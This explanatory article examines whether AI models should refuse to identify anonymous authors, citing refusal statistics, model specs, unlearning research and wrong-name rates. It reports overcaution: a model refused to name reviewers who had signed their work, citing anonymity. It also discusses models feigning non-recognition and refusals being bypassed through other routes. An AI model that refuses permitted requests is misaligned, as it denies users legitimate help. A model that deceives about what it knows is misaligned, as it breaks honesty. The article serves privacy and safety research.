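With the short prompt, Anthropic's model correctly named 157 Reddit users over the direct connection and 22 through Claude Code. Wrong names fell proportionally more, from 139 to 12. The model can therefore already refuse most of these requests. It isn't clear why it does so on one route and not the other, since the texts and prompts were the same. But refusals in Claude Code do little to protect writers while an attacker can use the direct connection instead.

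Pressing the model for an answer mostly produced wrong names. On the direct connection, the long prompt led to 24 more correct names and 160 more wrong ones for Reddit comments than the short prompt did.

Across the eight tests, Fable 5.2 refused 1,244 times. It mentioned the harm of naming the wrong person in 83% of those refusals, privacy in 14% and a policy in 3%. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but if it refuses mainly because it might be wrong, it will refuse less as it becomes more accurate, and so expose the people it recognises best. Training would have to teach it that naming the right person can also cause harm.

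### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) commits to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI". This is most naturally read as protecting the person using the chatbot, who in the example is the manager. The document also rules out using models for "persecution or mass surveillance", and lists sharing inaccurate and damaging information about a person among the errors a model should avoid. That would cover misidentifying the nurse but not identifying the nurse correctly.

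OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the most basic commitments unchanged. But the explanation of the strictest rules' purpose now puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information". An anonymous nurse's name is private, so this could cover the manager's request. The phrase doesn't settle whether a name the model has worked out for itself counts as exposed information. Desai and colleagues' results can't settle this either, because OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a month before the new version.

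A rule against naming authors would also need a level of authority. OpenAI ranks its instructions by who can override them. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation, so a ban at that level would stop literary scholars as well as stalkers. Users can switch off a user-level default, so it would stop only people who left it on. Developers and users can't change a system-level rule, but OpenAI can vary it by product or type of user, so it could refuse the manager and still allow approved researchers to ask.

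Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with the constitution Anthropic has written for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Anthropic's approach leaves more to the model's judgment. Claude's judgment on naming anonymous authors isn't consistent, as the difference between Claude Code and the direct connection shows.

### Faces and voices

Companies have been more cautious about faces and voices. Chatbots that accept photographs have generally declined to name a stranger from the face alone, though they may read out a caption or a name badge. OpenAI also trained GPT-4o, an older model, not to identify people by their voices. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, OpenAI reported that the released model refused in 98% of test cases where it should have, compared with 83% for an early version. Companies therefore know how to teach this kind of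 refusal, although a test of ordinary requests is weak evidence of how a model would respond to determined attackers.

The distinction between identifying someone by their face and by their name badge applies fairly well to writing. If a review contains the words "as I showed in my 2019 paper", a model that reports whose paper it was is using information the reviewer supplied. Naming the reviewer from sentence rhythm and an objection they often raise is closer to face recognition.

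The comparison with photographs fails when the subject of a text reveals its author. A model can describe a photograph without naming anyone, but it can hardly discuss a specialised paper without knowing who works in the field. In Desai and colleagues' test, Opus 5.5 named a co-author of about half of the papers when they asked it only who studied the problem. A student looking for a supervisor might ask the same thing. No company could make its model refuse such questions without making it much less useful. A rule against naming authors would therefore protect scientists with a narrow specialism less than it would protect someone whose style is the main clue.

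### Can a model tell that a text is anonymous?

A model can easily mistake a text copied without its byline for one that never had a byline, because the two look the same. In Desai and colleagues' comparison of the two routes, Fable 5.2 with the long prompt in Claude Code refused to say who wrote 268 journal reviews, and in 135 of those refusals it mentioned the reviewer's anonymity. But all of these reviewers had signed their reviews. On Reddit, where people do write under invented names, it mentioned anonymity in only 19 of 199 refusals. It seems to have gone by the genre, since these looked like peer reviews, most of which are anonymous.

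A rule based on public records would be better than one based on genre, though genre is a reasonable clue. A model with web search could name the author of a text if it found a page that carried both the text and the name, and would otherwise decline. Someone who had copied a magazine story without its byline would get the author's name. The manager would not get the nurse's name, because no page carries it with the complaint. For a Reddit comment, the model would find the username and give only that.

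Under this rule, a model would sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as one about a signed article that search engines don't cover. But refusing to name a willing author wastes a few minutes of the user's time, which is less serious than naming an unwilling author, who could lose their job.

### Declining without lying

A model could also protect the nurse by pretending not to recognise the writing, but that would conflict with OpenAI's rules. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the value of honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The model can truthfully say "I don't name anonymous authors" whether or not it recognises the nurse, whereas "I can't tell who wrote this" may be false.

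A company that trained its model to deny knowing people might also harm the writers it meant to protect, by spoiling the familiarity question they can use to estimate their risk. The company's own tests would be harder to interpret too, since a low score could mean either that the model didn't recognise the authors or that it had been trained to hide that it did.

There is little sign that models now withhold the names of authors they recognise. On the direct connection, when the model named nobody, it usually said it couldn't identify the writer. These replies were concentrated among writers it had rated unfamiliar, as one would expect if the answers were honest. In Claude Code, however, the model often refused even for familiar writers.

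A model trained not to name anonymous authors could still reveal them in its reasoning. If it writes "this is probably the night nurse who blogs about staffing" before declining to answer, anyone who can read the reasoning will see the guess. OpenAI hides this reasoning from users, except perhaps in summary, but some other companies show it. It would be safer to train models to decline before trying to identify the author.

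### Making a model forget an author

A model that had never learned anything about the nurse would not need training to withhold the nurse's name. Unlearning methods try to approximate this by training a finished model further to remove particular knowledge while keeping the rest. Research from 2025 and 2026 has dealt mostly with dangerous knowledge and copyrighted text, and it gives little reason to rely on unlearning to protect anonymous authors.

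The closest test to this problem is in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), which examines when a model's imitation of a writer might infringe copyright under EU law. The researchers trained models on particular works in English and Dutch, then applied an unlearning method. Scores for similarity to the originals in writing style and narrative voice fell from nearly 1.0 to about 0.25–0.35, but some outputs were still nearly identical in other respects, such as characters or setting. The test also measured imitation rather than recognition, so a model that can no longer write like a novelist may still be able to recognise the novelist's work.

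Unlearned knowledge often comes back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test by Deeb and Roger in which researchers make a model forget a set of facts, retrain it on some of them and then ask about the others. If the model had lost the facts, retraining on some should not restore the rest. In their 2024 experiments, more than 88% of the lost knowledge returned. The 2026 paper proposes a method that resists retraining better, and tests it on knowledge about cyberattacks. According to *KUDA* (2026), training a model on material it was supposed to keep, or storing its numbers less precisely to save space, can also bring back the forgotten material.

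The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports research concluding that unlearning is about as robust as ordinary safety training, because both mostly hide knowledge without removing it. Unlearning may be good enough for a closed model, since outsiders can't freely retrain it, but it offers little protection for a model that anyone can download, where refusals are also easiest to undo.

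The survey reports that after unlearning, a model can give worse answers to harmless questions that contain words from the forgotten material. If a company made its model forget a statistician, the model might give poor answers about the statistician's methods. Authors who have published more are easier to recognise, but forgetting them would also require the model to lose more useful knowledge.

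Pseudonymous writers would also have to tell the company which accounts are theirs before it could remove what a model has learned about them, and this would create the record they were trying to avoid. Even if the removal were perfect, the model could still compare the nurse's complaint with signed emails that the hospital pasted into the same prompt.

### What refusals could achieve

Many people have stayed anonymous because investigators who could have identified them rarely had reason to spend the time. Lermen and colleagues call this protection "practical obscurity". Their agent used the same kinds of clues as a skilled investigator, but did in minutes what might take a person hours. The best argument for training models to refuse is that refusals can restore some of the effort that used to protect people, even if they don't stop everyone.

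The people at risk can do little about what they have already written, but companies can train their models to refuse to name authors. For now, the models that are best at naming authors are closed ones. The table estimates what would happen to the ICML reviewers if refusals always worked. The estimate uses the best model that would still answer, among those that Desai and colleagues ran on these reviews.

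| Companies whose models refuse | Best remaining model | Reviews named | Effective set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fable 5.2 | 55.5% | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% | 2.7 |
| Anthropic and Google | GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% | 4.5 |
| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 19 |

Training models not to name anonymous authors would do little for these reviewers if only one company did it, but if all three did, the anonymity set would be about ten times larger than it is now.

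The last row is probably too optimistic, because DeepSeek's model isn't the best open one. Desai and colleagues tested whether models could tell if a person or an AI had supplied a text's prose, and which had supplied its ideas. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, judged both correctly for 63% of texts and did much better than DeepSeek's model on each. The researchers didn't ask Kimi to name human authors.

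Open models are also improving. Kimi's 63% in 2026 was slightly better than the 59% that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 achieved in 2025, while the leading closed model had reached 91%. If open models are about a year behind at naming authors too, refusals would delay the threat more than remove it. A delay is worth something to a reviewer whose decision the authors will have forgotten by then, but less to a whistleblower who expects to stay in the same industry for decades.

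People also find ways around refusals. Lermen and colleagues' agent refused or abstained on 22 of the 33 scientists' interviews, but still appeared to identify nine of the scientists. A refusal also restricts only a company's customers, since its staff may have access to a version of the model that answers.

### Wrong names

Refusals protect innocent people as well as authors. Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with a stated confidence of at least 80% in 0.3% of all its answers on the public texts, compared with 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek's model. Even at the lowest of these rates, a million questions about similar texts would produce 3,000 confident false accusations.

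Wrongly naming someone as an anonymous author can do damage that a denial may not undo. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* describes how the journalist John Carreyrou argued in the New York Times that the computer scientist Adam Back had created Bitcoin under the name Satoshi Nakamoto. After stylometric software gave unsatisfactory results, Carreyrou compared vocabulary, hyphenation and British spellings by hand. Back denies being Satoshi. Many people assume that Bitcoin's inventor owns a fortune in the currency, so anyone wrongly named could attract thieves as well as reporters. A chatbot could cause the same trouble for someone who can't get a newspaper to print their denial.

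But if only the most accurate models refused, false accusations could increase. For every 1,000 public texts in Desai and colleagues' tests, Fable 5.2 gave about 34 wrong names with at least 25% confidence, and DeepSeek's model gave about 670. If Claude refused to name an author, a manager might get a name from DeepSeek within a minute and believe it. Refusals would work better if they also explained that the names models give are often wrong.

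### People with good reasons to ask

Scholars still argue about who wrote old anonymous texts, as they once did about the Federalist Papers. A rule against naming anonymous authors could exempt those who died long ago, since they can no longer lose their jobs or be sued, although the model would sometimes have to guess a text's age.

Fraud investigation is a harder case. A travel website may want to know whether one person wrote 40 glowing reviews of the same hotel. The model could answer without naming anyone, but someone looking for a former partner's secret account needs the same comparison. A company could limit such comparisons to approved organisations, but it would have to decide which ones deserve approval.

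Refusals could also leave the public less informed. Piper and others learned that models could recognise them because a model answered. Desai and colleagues, who told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publication, argue that most anonymous writers probably don't know a single text can identify them. If models stopped answering, fewer people would find out, and those who did would find it harder to convince others.

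Writers checking their own drafts don't need the model to name them, so it could instead rate how recognisable a draft is. But the model can't verify who wrote the text. In the example of 100 possible authors, a manager who submitted the nurse's complaint and got the rating "easily recognisable" could rule out the 50 people the model never recognises. It would be safer for the model to mark unusual phrases and specific facts without revealing whether it recognised anyone. The nurse would know what to change before sending the complaint, and the manager could find most of the marked phrases and facts by reading it closely.
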